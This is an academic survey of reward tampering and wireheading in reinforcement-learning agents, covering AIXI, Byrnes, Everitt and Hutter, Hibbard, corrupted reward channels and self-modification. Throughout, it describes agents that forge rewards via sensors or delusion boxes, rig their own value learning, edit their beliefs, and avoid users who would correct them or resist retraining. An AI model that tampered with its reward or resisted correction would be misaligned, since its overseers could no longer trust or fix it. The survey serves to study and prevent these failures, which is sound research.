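Turner does not extend his conclusion to AIXI. He says that AIXI would maximise its reward and, unless that reward were something like a constant, would kill people and then wirehead forever. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, real agents trained with reinforcement learning do not approach AIXI as they improve.

The writer Gwern objected that Turner's argument covers only a narrow class of algorithms. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the dispute, Gwern holds that a broad range of algorithms do optimize for reward. His example is AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by using a neural network and a tree search through possible continuations of the game. A win or a loss determines the reward, and Gwern argues that the program pursues this reward however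 its designers trained it. Turner replies that a system does optimize reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search that scores outcomes by reward, but he doesn't think this describes AlphaZero as a whole.

Part of this disagreement is about what "pursuing the reward" means. AlphaZero's search covers only the board and the rules of the game, so for AlphaZero the phrase means pursuing a win. The search cannot include a plan to alter the reward value stored in the computer's memory.

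By Turner's test, MC-AIXI-CTW falls in the same category as AIXI. It has no trained policy and chooses actions by searching for the largest sum of predicted rewards. It therefore pursues reward by design, and Turner's argument about trained policies gives no reason to expect it to refuse a lever that increases its reward.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) describes an agent that plans with a learned world model but cannot look up the true reward for an imagined plan. The agent instead ranks plans by a value function, a learned estimate of future reward that may be wrong about situations the agent has never experienced. Byrnes concludes that such an agent generally has a goal, but that the goal is generally not to maximize the reward signal.

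His reason lies in how the agent learns the value function. A common method, temporal difference learning, adjusts it according to the error

$$\delta = r + V(h') - V(h)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, and $V(h)$ and $V(h')$ are the estimates of future reward before and after the step. (This version omits discounting.) Suppose that a cleaning robot expects a reward of 1 for collecting some dirt and receives exactly 1, with no change in what it expects later. The error is zero, so its values stay the same. The robot might then read in a manual that a light-beam sensor produces its reward. Its world model would improve, but nothing would make the sensor itself valuable, because "collecting dirt" already predicts the reward. Byrnes calls this effect "finders keepers".

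By contrast, the agent in Cohen and colleagues' magic box example gains by testing whether its reward depends on the box or the camera. Byrnes's agent might fully understand the camera and still value only what the box measures. Byrnes does not rule out wireheading. He distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent prefers more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, in which it cares about nothing else. He expects the weak drive to be the more likely problem.

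One accident could change the robot's values. If a loose thread drifted into the beam, the robot would receive reward without any dirt. The prediction error would be positive, and the learning rule would raise the value of whatever the robot was representing at the time, perhaps including the beam. Byrnes gives this process more weight in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), arguing that continued learning draws an agent's desires ever closer to its reward function, including the function's errors. He counts wireheading as a special case of this process.

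Designers could stop updating the value function at some point, but the agent would then have to apply old values to new situations and concepts. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma. The agent might also protect its own values by avoiding experiences that would change them, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes to keep from getting addicted. This helps only if its values are already good. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* still treats reward function design as a central problem. Its example is the game-playing planner MuZero, which would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

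MC-AIXI-CTW has no separate value function that could lag behind its predictions, but its trees usually can't predict a lever's effect until the agent has experienced it. AIXI could work out the effect in advance, for instance after seeing the program that calculates its reward. The better an approximation can predict reward from such indirect evidence, the less it depends on discovering tampering by accident.

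### Policies that copy a planner

Some agents learn to imitate a planner so that they can act without a slow search. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes more generally between direct and amortised optimisers. A direct optimiser, such as an AIXI-like planner, compares the consequences of specific courses of action, while an amortised optimiser learns a mapping from situations to solutions.

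To distil a planner into a policy, a designer can run the planner on many histories $h$, record its chosen actions $a^*$, and train a network to make the following sum small:

$$-\sum_{h} \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h)$$

The formula contains no reward. The network learns to tamper if the planner tampered in the recorded examples. Otherwise, nothing in particular would lead it to tamper.

MC-AIXI-CTW and a distilled policy may respond differently if the lever breaks. In the Cheese Maze example, three successful pulls gave the lever an expected reward of about 27, compared with 20 for the cheese. Suppose the lever then breaks and pulling it gives a reward of 0. By the same simplified calculation, two failed pulls reduce its expected reward to about 18, so MC-AIXI-CTW goes back to the cheese. A distilled policy with fixed parameters may keep pulling, unless its training examples included planners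 that gave up on broken levers. It may also miss a new and better way to tamper that the planner would have found.

This separation weakens when an agent continues to search. AlphaZero uses its network to guide the search, trains the network to copy the results, and repeats. If its simulations included a way to tamper, the search could discover it and the network would learn it. Imitation may also produce a network that does some planning internally. Byrnes notes that a model-free network may or may not develop foresighted planning, and that the goal of such planning may or may not match the reward. We cannot tell from the training formula alone which of these a distilled policy has learned.

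## Agents that learn a utility function from the reward

A planner that ranks actions by predicted reward will tamper whenever it predicts that tampering will yield the most reward. Some researchers therefore propose that the agent instead treat each reward as evidence about what its designers value, and pursue what they value. A forged reward should then be useless to the agent, because it provides no information about how good the world is.

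A utility function gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. Designers could write one for chess, but nobody knows how to write one for a goal such as making people happy, so the agent has to learn it. It can learn from evidence other than a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes Stuart Russell's "assistance game", in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility and infers that utility from the person's behaviour. The machine isn't given its reward function at the start, so it has a reason to gather information about it.

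### Two sets of beliefs

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, develops the idea for an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. In their running example, a judge looks at a chess game and gives 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the number it receives, which may differ from the judge's if the agent has altered its sensor.

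The agent has two sets of beliefs, one of which is an ordinary world model called $B$. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ in that state. The state includes the condition of the sensor, so if the agent has rewired the sensor to show 1, $B$ predicts a reward of 1 with near certainty.

The other set, $C$, concerns what is valuable. It starts from a prior $C(u)$, which gives a weight to each candidate utility function $u$. These weights imply how likely each reward would be if the sensor were honest:

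$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u \,:\, u(s) = r} C(u)$$

When the agent receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that would have given a different number and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The result is the updated belief $C(u \mid s, r)$. Let $\bar u(s, r)$ be the average utility of state $s$ under this updated belief. The agent scores an action by

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, \bar u(s, r)$$

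The agent considers a possible state and reward, works out what it would believe about utility after observing them, and uses those beliefs to evaluate the state.

An agent that learns its utility function has a good reason to judge plans by its later beliefs. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a delivery drone that doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work, but could find out at a small cost. By its present beliefs, the drone would gain nothing from finding out, so it has to judge the plan by what it will believe afterwards. The risk, which Armstrong (2015) describes in *Motivated Value Selection*, is that an agent that can affect its future values may avoid a question, or ask it in a way it expects to change the answer.

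The formula for $V(a)$ does not prevent wireheading. Every utility function consistent with a reward of $r$ in state $s$ has $u(s) = r$, so the average utility of that state is also $r$. $V(a)$ therefore equals the expected reward, and the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser. It expects that if it forges a reward of 1, it will conclude that the state has a utility of 1.

### The restriction to consistent actions

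Everitt and Hutter's solution uses the fact that $B$ predicts the reward that will arrive, while $C$ describes the reward that an honest sensor would deliver. They assume that the two agree whenever the sensor is intact:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r$$

They then let the agent take an action only if this equation holds in every state the action might lead to. They assume that at least one action is "consistency preserving" in this sense, and the agent takes whichever of these actions has the highest $V(a)$.

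The restriction removes the incentive because it fixes the agent's average future belief. Let $C(r \mid s, u)$ be 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. For any permitted action,

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, \frac{C(u)\, C(r \mid s, u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)$$

The average belief after the reward equals the belief before it, a version of a principle that Armstrong had called the conservation of expected ethics. Putting this into the formula for $V(a)$ gives the theorem:

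$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The agent chooses by how good it currently expects each state to be, rather than by the reward it expects to receive, so it gains nothing by changing the reward signal. It can still learn from rewards, since a single reward may change its beliefs a lot. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

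The agent only has to compare two probabilities, so its designers don't have to list forbidden acts, predict which movements would damage a sensor, or find the part of a neural network that represents a damaged sensor.

### A chess example with numbers

Suppose the agent can bring about either a neutral position or a lost one, and can also set its sensor to any reading. It considers two utility functions. The correct one, $u_1$, rates a loss at −1 and has a prior weight of 2/3. The other, $u_2$, rates a loss at 1 and has a prior weight of 1/3. Both rate the neutral position at 0.

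| Action | Predicted reward ($B$) | Honest reward ($C$) | $V(a)$ | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | 0 | Yes |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | The same | −1/3 | Yes |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 for certain | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | 1 | No |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ is consistent with a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent expects to become certain of $u_2$ and to consider the loss a success. With the restriction, it chooses the neutral position.

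Some tampering can pass the test. Everitt and Hutter count a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 as permitted in this example, but by their own definition it is permitted only in the neutral position. In the lost position, the swap would raise the probability of a reward of 1 from 1/3 to 2/3. If the two utility functions had equal weights, both probabilities would be 1/2 and the swap would pass there too. Under the theorem, the agent has no incentive to make the swap, but the swap could still happen by accident, and the agent would then learn the opposite of the truth.

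### The experiment

Everitt and Hutter also built a toy model with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. The sensor could show the reward accurately, reverse its sign, always show the lowest reward (−3), or always show the highest (3). The agent could go directly to any state, and there were ten candidate utility functions.

A standard reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor showed 3. The restricted agent inferred the prior over utility functions from its reward predictions in two states with honest sensors, and under most settings it could choose only the honest states. Even the sign-reversing sensor usually failed the test, because the prior was not symmetrical.

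This confirms that the rule works when its assumptions hold. It is weak evidence about agents with learned world models, because the experimenters supplied the reward predictions, including exactly how each sensor setting affects the reward. An approximate AIXI agent would have to learn this.

### Where the prior comes from

Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose a prior over utility functions that agrees with the world model. One method, which they used in their experiment, is for the designers to find some states in which they are sure the sensor is accurate, then solve linear equations for the weights that make $C$ match $B$ there. The number of trusted states must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of possible rewards. Two states can be enough for ten functions and seven rewards, but a million functions and a hundred rewards would require at least 10,000.

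Designers could instead choose the prior first and derive the reward predictions from it, but they would then have to specify how every state of the world changes the reward on its way to the agent. Everitt and Hutter point out that designers who could do this could simply tell the agent to maximise the judge's original number.

The choice of candidate utility functions also matters. One possible candidate rates a state by the reward that arrives after any tampering. No reward can be evidence against this function, just as none could be evidence against the camera explanation in the magic box example. If this function had nearly all the weight, fixing the sensor at 1 would pass the consistency test, and the agent would do it. Everitt and Hutter suggest limiting the candidates to functions that ignore the sensor, or hoping that harmful ones start with too little weight to matter.

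Similar problems affect agents that learn from other kinds of evidence. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent learning the intended reward directly needs a rule for how likely each piece of user feedback is, given what the user wants. The agent can't learn this rule from data because it never observes the intended reward, so its designers have to supply the rule. One proposed rule treats the user as approximately rational. This rule doesn't describe feedback that the agent has corrupted, and an agent with a wrong rule may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

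### When learned beliefs don't agree

The consistency test requires exact equality, which learned predictions rarely achieve. Suppose every candidate utility function gives a state a reward of 1, so $C$ gives this reward a probability of 1. After three reward bits equal to 1, a context tree like those in MC-AIXI-CTW gives another 1 a probability of only 0.875. The test would reject an honest action because the agent has too little data.

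A related difficulty is that AIXI's mixture gives some weight to a vast range of environments, probably including some in which an ordinary action breaks the sensor. Since the equation must hold in every state with positive probability, the agent might have no permitted action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the equation could instead hold on average over states, or only approximately, but leave both questions open.

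Requiring only approximate equality would bring back some of the incentive to tamper. Suppose the test allows a difference of 0.05 in the probability of each reward. The agent could then tamper to move 0.05 of probability from a reward of −1 to a reward of 1, which raises $V(a)$ by 0.1. An agent that searches for the highest $V(a)$ will prefer such an action to an otherwise equal honest one.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, caution against drawing strong conclusions about practical agents from Bayesian results, because neural networks update their beliefs imperfectly. But they expect more intelligent agents to come closer to the Bayesian ideal. That might make the two sets of beliefs easier to keep consistent, although it wouldn't supply the prior over utilities.

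### Learning that the agent can steer

The theorem covers a single action. When an agent learns and acts over many steps, keeping its average belief fixed may not be enough to prevent manipulation. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process "unriggable" if no policy can change the average reward function that the agent expects to learn, and shows that an agent can still manipulate such a process.

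In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and whether its reward function favours white or black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward function without changing which side it will play. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

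They proposed a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable" learning, in which the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. They tested the difference in a small grid where an agent could collect money, for a reward of 10 if its proper career was banking, or a stethoscope, for a reward of 1 if its proper career was medicine. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The agent could ask its father, who was nearby, or its mother, who was further away, and they treated the mother's answer as correct.

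When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking. This left it officially undecided, so it took the money and counted half of the 10. It scored 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the correct one. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the learning was unriggable, but the agent asked its father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 and actually earned 2.45 on average.

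An agent that instead pursued the career its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her earned 0.9 and 5.0 in the same two situations. It had nothing to gain from avoiding the question or asking someone else. But the designers must define this hypothetical question in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can change while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

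### Rewards that are already corrupt

Value reinforcement learning also assumes that the sensor reports reward accurately unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) drop this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces an observed reward of 1. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

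Their impossibility result is that if any corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. A true reward of $r$ in the original becomes $1 - r$ in the mirror image, and the corruption function is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If its actions earn 80 in true reward over 100 steps in one environment, they earn 20 in the other. The robot cannot tell whether the shower reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the reverse.

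Some knowledge about the corruption is therefore necessary, but a small amount may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues consider environments in which only a few states are corrupt, many states have a high true reward, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that uses observed rewards only as evidence of true reward. Both can have a regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

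The agent that treats reward as evidence can fail because it has nothing to check that evidence against. After exploring, it settles in whichever state looks best under its prior. There is another environment with the same observed rewards in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. This requires only two corrupt states. This is a worst-case result, so such an agent may often do well, but it cannot tell from its observations when it is doing badly.

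### Checking rewards from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state. If the reward observed there is corrupt, the agent has no other evidence to check it against. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, a robot that receives a falsely high reward in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

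Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives corrupt information. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state A and 1 in state B. Either observation could be false, so the true rewards of A and B could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives information about both rewards in each state. If it receives "A is 0, B is 1" in both states, this must be true, since otherwise both states would be corrupt.

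More generally, let $q$ be the largest possible number of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. For example, if up to three states may be corrupt, observations from seven states are enough, because at least four, a majority, will be correct.

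They judge that stories about human values, or careful human evaluations in a laboratory, could realistically meet this condition. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's actions mostly provide evidence about nearby states. If the agent misreads those actions in one place, it may conclude that the person wants it to stay there and never find evidence that it is wrong.

The guarantee covers errors that depend on where the agent is. It doesn't cover stories all biased in the same way, or a delusion box that the agent builds, corrupting information it previously received correctly. Everitt and colleagues list this kind of changing corruption as an open problem. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) later considered corruption that the agent causes itself. In its setup, the agent asks a user about an action, and the user rates it, taking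 its long-term consequences into account. If tampering adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the agent asks about, it gives the agent no reason to favour the action that tampers.

### Choosing at random among good options

When no independent evidence is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should optimise less strictly. A "quantilising" agent explores every state, picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If $q$ of the $N$ states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the best threshold is $1 - \sqrt{q/N}$, and the average regret per step is at most

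$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent has at most a 1 in 32 chance of choosing the corrupt one, and its regret is no more than about 0.06.

They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. For comparison, its last column gives the reward from choosing among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile with equal probability.

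| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | Even draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better with two or four goal tiles, although its results varied widely from run to run. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, it earned far less than a uniform random choice would have given, so it must have chosen the corrupt tile most of the time.

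The method depends on there being more honest ways than corrupt ones to get a high reward. Everitt and colleagues think this is plausible when tampering takes a rare and deliberate sequence of actions. It would not hold if the agent could use a delusion box anywhere. If every situation had an honest and a deluded version, half of all states would be corrupt, and the formula would guarantee only that regret is at most about 0.91.

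## Agents that value modelled outcomes instead of a signal

Designers could write an agent's utility function themselves instead of having the agent learn one from its rewards. The agent would apply this function to the future its world model predicts, so it would gain nothing from a forged reward unless the forgery also raised the utility.

### One robot, two tampering plans

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent that gives a utility to its whole history of actions and observations. It takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

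$$\sum_h P(h \mid a)\, u(h)$$

where $h$ is a possible complete history, $P(h \mid a)$ is its probability if the agent takes action $a$ now, and $u(h)$ is its utility. Dewey called this an observation-utility maximiser.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, bases utility on the hidden state of the world, such as the amount of dirt on the floor, which the agent infers from its history. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine a rule they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. Under this rule, the agent still uses a reward function, but it scores every predicted future with its current one, even if the plan would change that function.

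The cleaning robot shows how these designs differ. As before, cleaning earns it 0.6 per step, and hanging a thread in the light beam takes three unrewarded steps and then yields 1 per step. Suppose that rewriting the reward program to return 1 also takes three steps, and that the robot stops cleaning after either kind of tampering. Over ten steps, the plans score as follows:

| The agent scores plans by | Cleaning | Rewriting the program | Hanging the thread |
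|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Present reward function | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Utility of the history (Dewey) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of the modelled floor (Hibbard) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that uses its current reward function evaluates a plan to rewrite the program by running the old program on the predicted dirt count. Rewriting the program removes no dirt, so the plan scores zero at every step and the agent rejects it. But the plan to use the thread scores 7 under the old program, because the thread raises the count itself. The agent therefore has no incentive to change its reward function, but it can still gain by feeding that function false inputs.

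Hibbard's agent predicts that the count will rise while the floor stays dirty, and it values only the state of the floor. Dewey's agent rejects both plans if its utility function can detect from the history that the robot rewrote the program or hung up a thread. Dewey's formula doesn't guarantee this, because it also allows a utility function that adds up the rewards in the history, which would make the agent an ordinary reward maximiser.

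Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function of the history exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can be defined to give reward only while the agent's actions match that policy. In one of their gridworlds, such a function would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. Designers who knew the right policy could program it directly, however. Without that knowledge, they would need a function that rewards the agent for finishing the task by any method.

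### Hibbard's delusion box examples

Hibbard's agent first looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history, favouring short programs. It then calculates

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

where $z$ is one way the hidden states could have developed and $u_q(h, z)$ is the utility in that case. If a clean floor has a utility of 1 and a dirty one 0, and the model makes a clean floor 90% likely, the utility is 0.9.

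In one of Hibbard's examples, the world has three on/off variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The variable $s$ follows a fixed rule 99% of the time and does the opposite the other 1%. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it sets a switch to match $r$. It can also turn on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it sees.

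Hibbard argues that, with enough training, the agent will very probably learn these rules, including how the box works. While it watches $s$, it can always match $r$, because $r$ is the last value of $s$. With the box on, it would have to guess $s$ from the rule, and its errors would build up until its expected utility fell toward 0.5, so it leaves the box off. In another example, the agent has to predict a variable that can change on only one step in four. By watching, it is right on three steps and guesses on the fourth, which gives an average utility of 0.875, compared with 0.5 with the box on.

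The agent avoids the box because it needs accurate information. Hibbard notes that this reason doesn't apply in a deterministic world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything and would neither gain nor lose by using the box. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid the box.

### When an agent keeps its utility function

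An agent that can rewrite its own code could replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, illustrate this with a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug lets it send a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

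| Agent | Utility function it applies | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have later | Either | Sets its utility to 1 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Is indifferent, so may change itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have later | Makes only harmless changes |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 10, the maximum, so the hedonistic agent sends the command. The realistic agent predicts that, if it sent the command, its later self would be satisfied with any move and would play badly. It does not exploit the bug, because its current utility function gives that future a low score.

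The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent's predictions and utilities depend on its actions in the world and its percepts, and not on the self-modifications themselves. Suppose that its original policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic measure. Then for every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy that the agent has given itself by step $t$, and $Q_1$ is the expected utility of an action under the original utility function. The agent may rewrite itself, perhaps to run faster, but its new policy always chooses actions that are as good as the old policy's under the original utility function.

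At each step of the proof, suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse than the old one after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so adopting that policy would reduce its expected utility, and an optimal agent wouldn't adopt it. Hibbard had proved a similar result for agents that change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that the agent is safe even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

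They also point out three problems that the theorem leaves open. The chess program might still alter the chessboard software to report wins that never happened, since this changes the percepts and not the utility function. The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do, but an agent with a learned model might not know this. A realistic agent also preserves the mistakes in its utility function, so it will resist designers who try to correct them.

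The ignorant agent's indifference to changes in itself can lead it to damage itself by accident, but it can also be useful when the designers want to correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues describe a gridworld where an agent should collect diamonds but its reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the program, and stepping on certain squares changes it. An ordinary reward maximiser would change the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collect both. An agent that uses its present reward function and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour would avoid the user and collect rocks. If it ignored this effect, it would have no reason to avoid the user, and would end up collecting diamonds as intended.

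These conclusions require the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world and not later versions of itself. If the agent foresees corrections, the function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it just to learn from the user's reaction.

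### AIXI with a general utility function

AIXI's formula contains a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace that sum with a function $u$ that gives a utility to every possible history. The value of a policy $\pi$ becomes

$$V_{\xi,u}^{\pi} = \int u \, dP_{\xi^\pi}$$

or in words, the average utility of the histories that the mixture ξ predicts if the agent follows $\pi$. The environments in the mixture no longer have to produce rewards.

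For some utility functions, this agent has no best policy. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can wait or act, and it receives $1 - 1/t$ if it first acts at step $t$. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. Acting one step later always gives more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous. This means that for any history, the gap between the best and worst utilities still possible shrinks to zero as more of the history becomes fixed. In the waiting example the gap never closes, because even after a million steps of waiting the agent could still end up with nearly 1 or with 0. A discounted sum of rewards satisfies the condition. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.9 per step, rewards after step 50 can add at most about 0.05 to the sum.

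Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists because only finitely many actions and percepts are possible at each step. Any sequence of ever better policies therefore contains policies that agree with one another for more and more steps, and so approach a limit. If $u$ is continuous, the values of these policies converge to the value of the limit policy, which is therefore at least as good as every policy in the sequence. In the waiting example, the policies "act at step 10", "act at step 100" and so on approach "never act", which has value 0. Alex Mennen's earlier proposal, *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, replaced the maximum in AIXI's formula with a supremum, the smallest number that no policy's value exceeds, which can exist even when no policy reaches it.

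The designers must also decide how to value a history that ends. Some programs in AIXI's mixture never output another percept, and Wyeth and Hutter discuss interpreting the missing probability either as the chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. The choice can change what the agent does. In another of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives it. The first step has a weight of 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if an ending means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst reward it considers possible, which is 1.

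### Finding the dirt in a learned model

All these agents need a utility function that applies to what they predict. Designers who write a model by hand can name the variable for dirt, but a learned model has no such labels.

In MC-AIXI-CTW's context trees, for instance, no count represents dirt. Designers could define utility over predicted observations, for example by assigning 1 to every camera image that shows no dirt. The robot could then earn full utility by covering its camera, as with the delusion box. Dewey's design lets the utility function take the covering action into account, but the designers would need to anticipate every such action.

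Hibbard's solution is to write a specification and have a program search the learned model for something that matches it. In his three-variable example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits only $r$. For a real agent, he suggests writing the specification with text, images or sounds, so that a utility function could refer to the health of a particular person. He assumes a matching algorithm exists but doesn't describe one. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps learning. The specification could also match several things.

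A neural network can summarise the history in a list of numbers, the belief state, and use it to predict what comes next. These numbers may contain information about dirt, and designers could train a reward function to read it. But Everitt and colleagues point out that retraining can change how the network encodes this information. One model might represent 90% confidence in a clean floor as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that read the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresaw this might resist further training of its world model.

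The belief state may also lack the necessary information. Training a network only to predict observations does not reward it for keeping track of dust behind a wardrobe if no later observation could reveal the dust.

Even when the information is there, the reward function may misread it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) responds to concerns about inaccurate models by arguing that they cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. Such accidents don't depend on the agent searching for its own mistakes, but a planner can find mistakes in its reward function by searching for the highest score. Suppose the reward function mistakes a dirty floor for a clean one in 1% of imagined futures, independently each time. Among 500 imagined futures with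 dirty floors, the chance of at least one such mistake is over 99%, and a planner that picks the highest score will favour a future where the floor is wrongly scored as clean.

### Agents that corrupt their own beliefs

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) uses causal diagrams to find which parts of itself an agent has a reason to change. Each part is a point in the diagram, and an arrow means that one part directly affects another. The agent can gain by interfering with a part only if a path of arrows leads from that part to the reward.

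If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, no path leads from the observations to the reward, and the agent has no reason to falsify what it sees. In practice, a reward has to depend on some observation. A robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt can then gain by closing its eyes. If the reward depends on the robot's beliefs instead, the main path is

$$\text{state} \to \text{observation} \to \text{belief} \to \text{reward}$$

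Closing its eyes no longer helps the robot, because it still believes that the dirt is there. But the reward now depends on that belief, which is stored in the robot's memory. A robot that can edit its memory could make itself believe that the floor is clean. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as evidence of a clean floor. Majha and colleagues consider it unclear whether an agent that updates by Bayes' rule could do this or would have any incentive to. Their gridworld experiments test tampering with rewards and observations, but not with beliefs.

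Whether the robot would edit its memory depends on which beliefs it uses to score the plan. If it uses the beliefs it will have afterwards, the edit scores highly, just as the new utility function did for the hedonistic chess program. If it uses its present model, it predicts a dirty floor and a false memory, and gives the plan a low score. To predict this, the robot needs a model that includes its own memory, an extension that Hibbard suggested. Without that extension, it would neither seek out such edits nor avoid them.

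An agent can also distort its beliefs without editing anything, by choosing what to observe. Hibbard keeps the model fixed after training in his proofs, but he expects real agents to keep learning. In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he notes that the utility function must depend on the entire history because the model does. If the agent scores an imagined future with the model it would have by then, it may prefer experiences that lead it to a model that produces higher scores.

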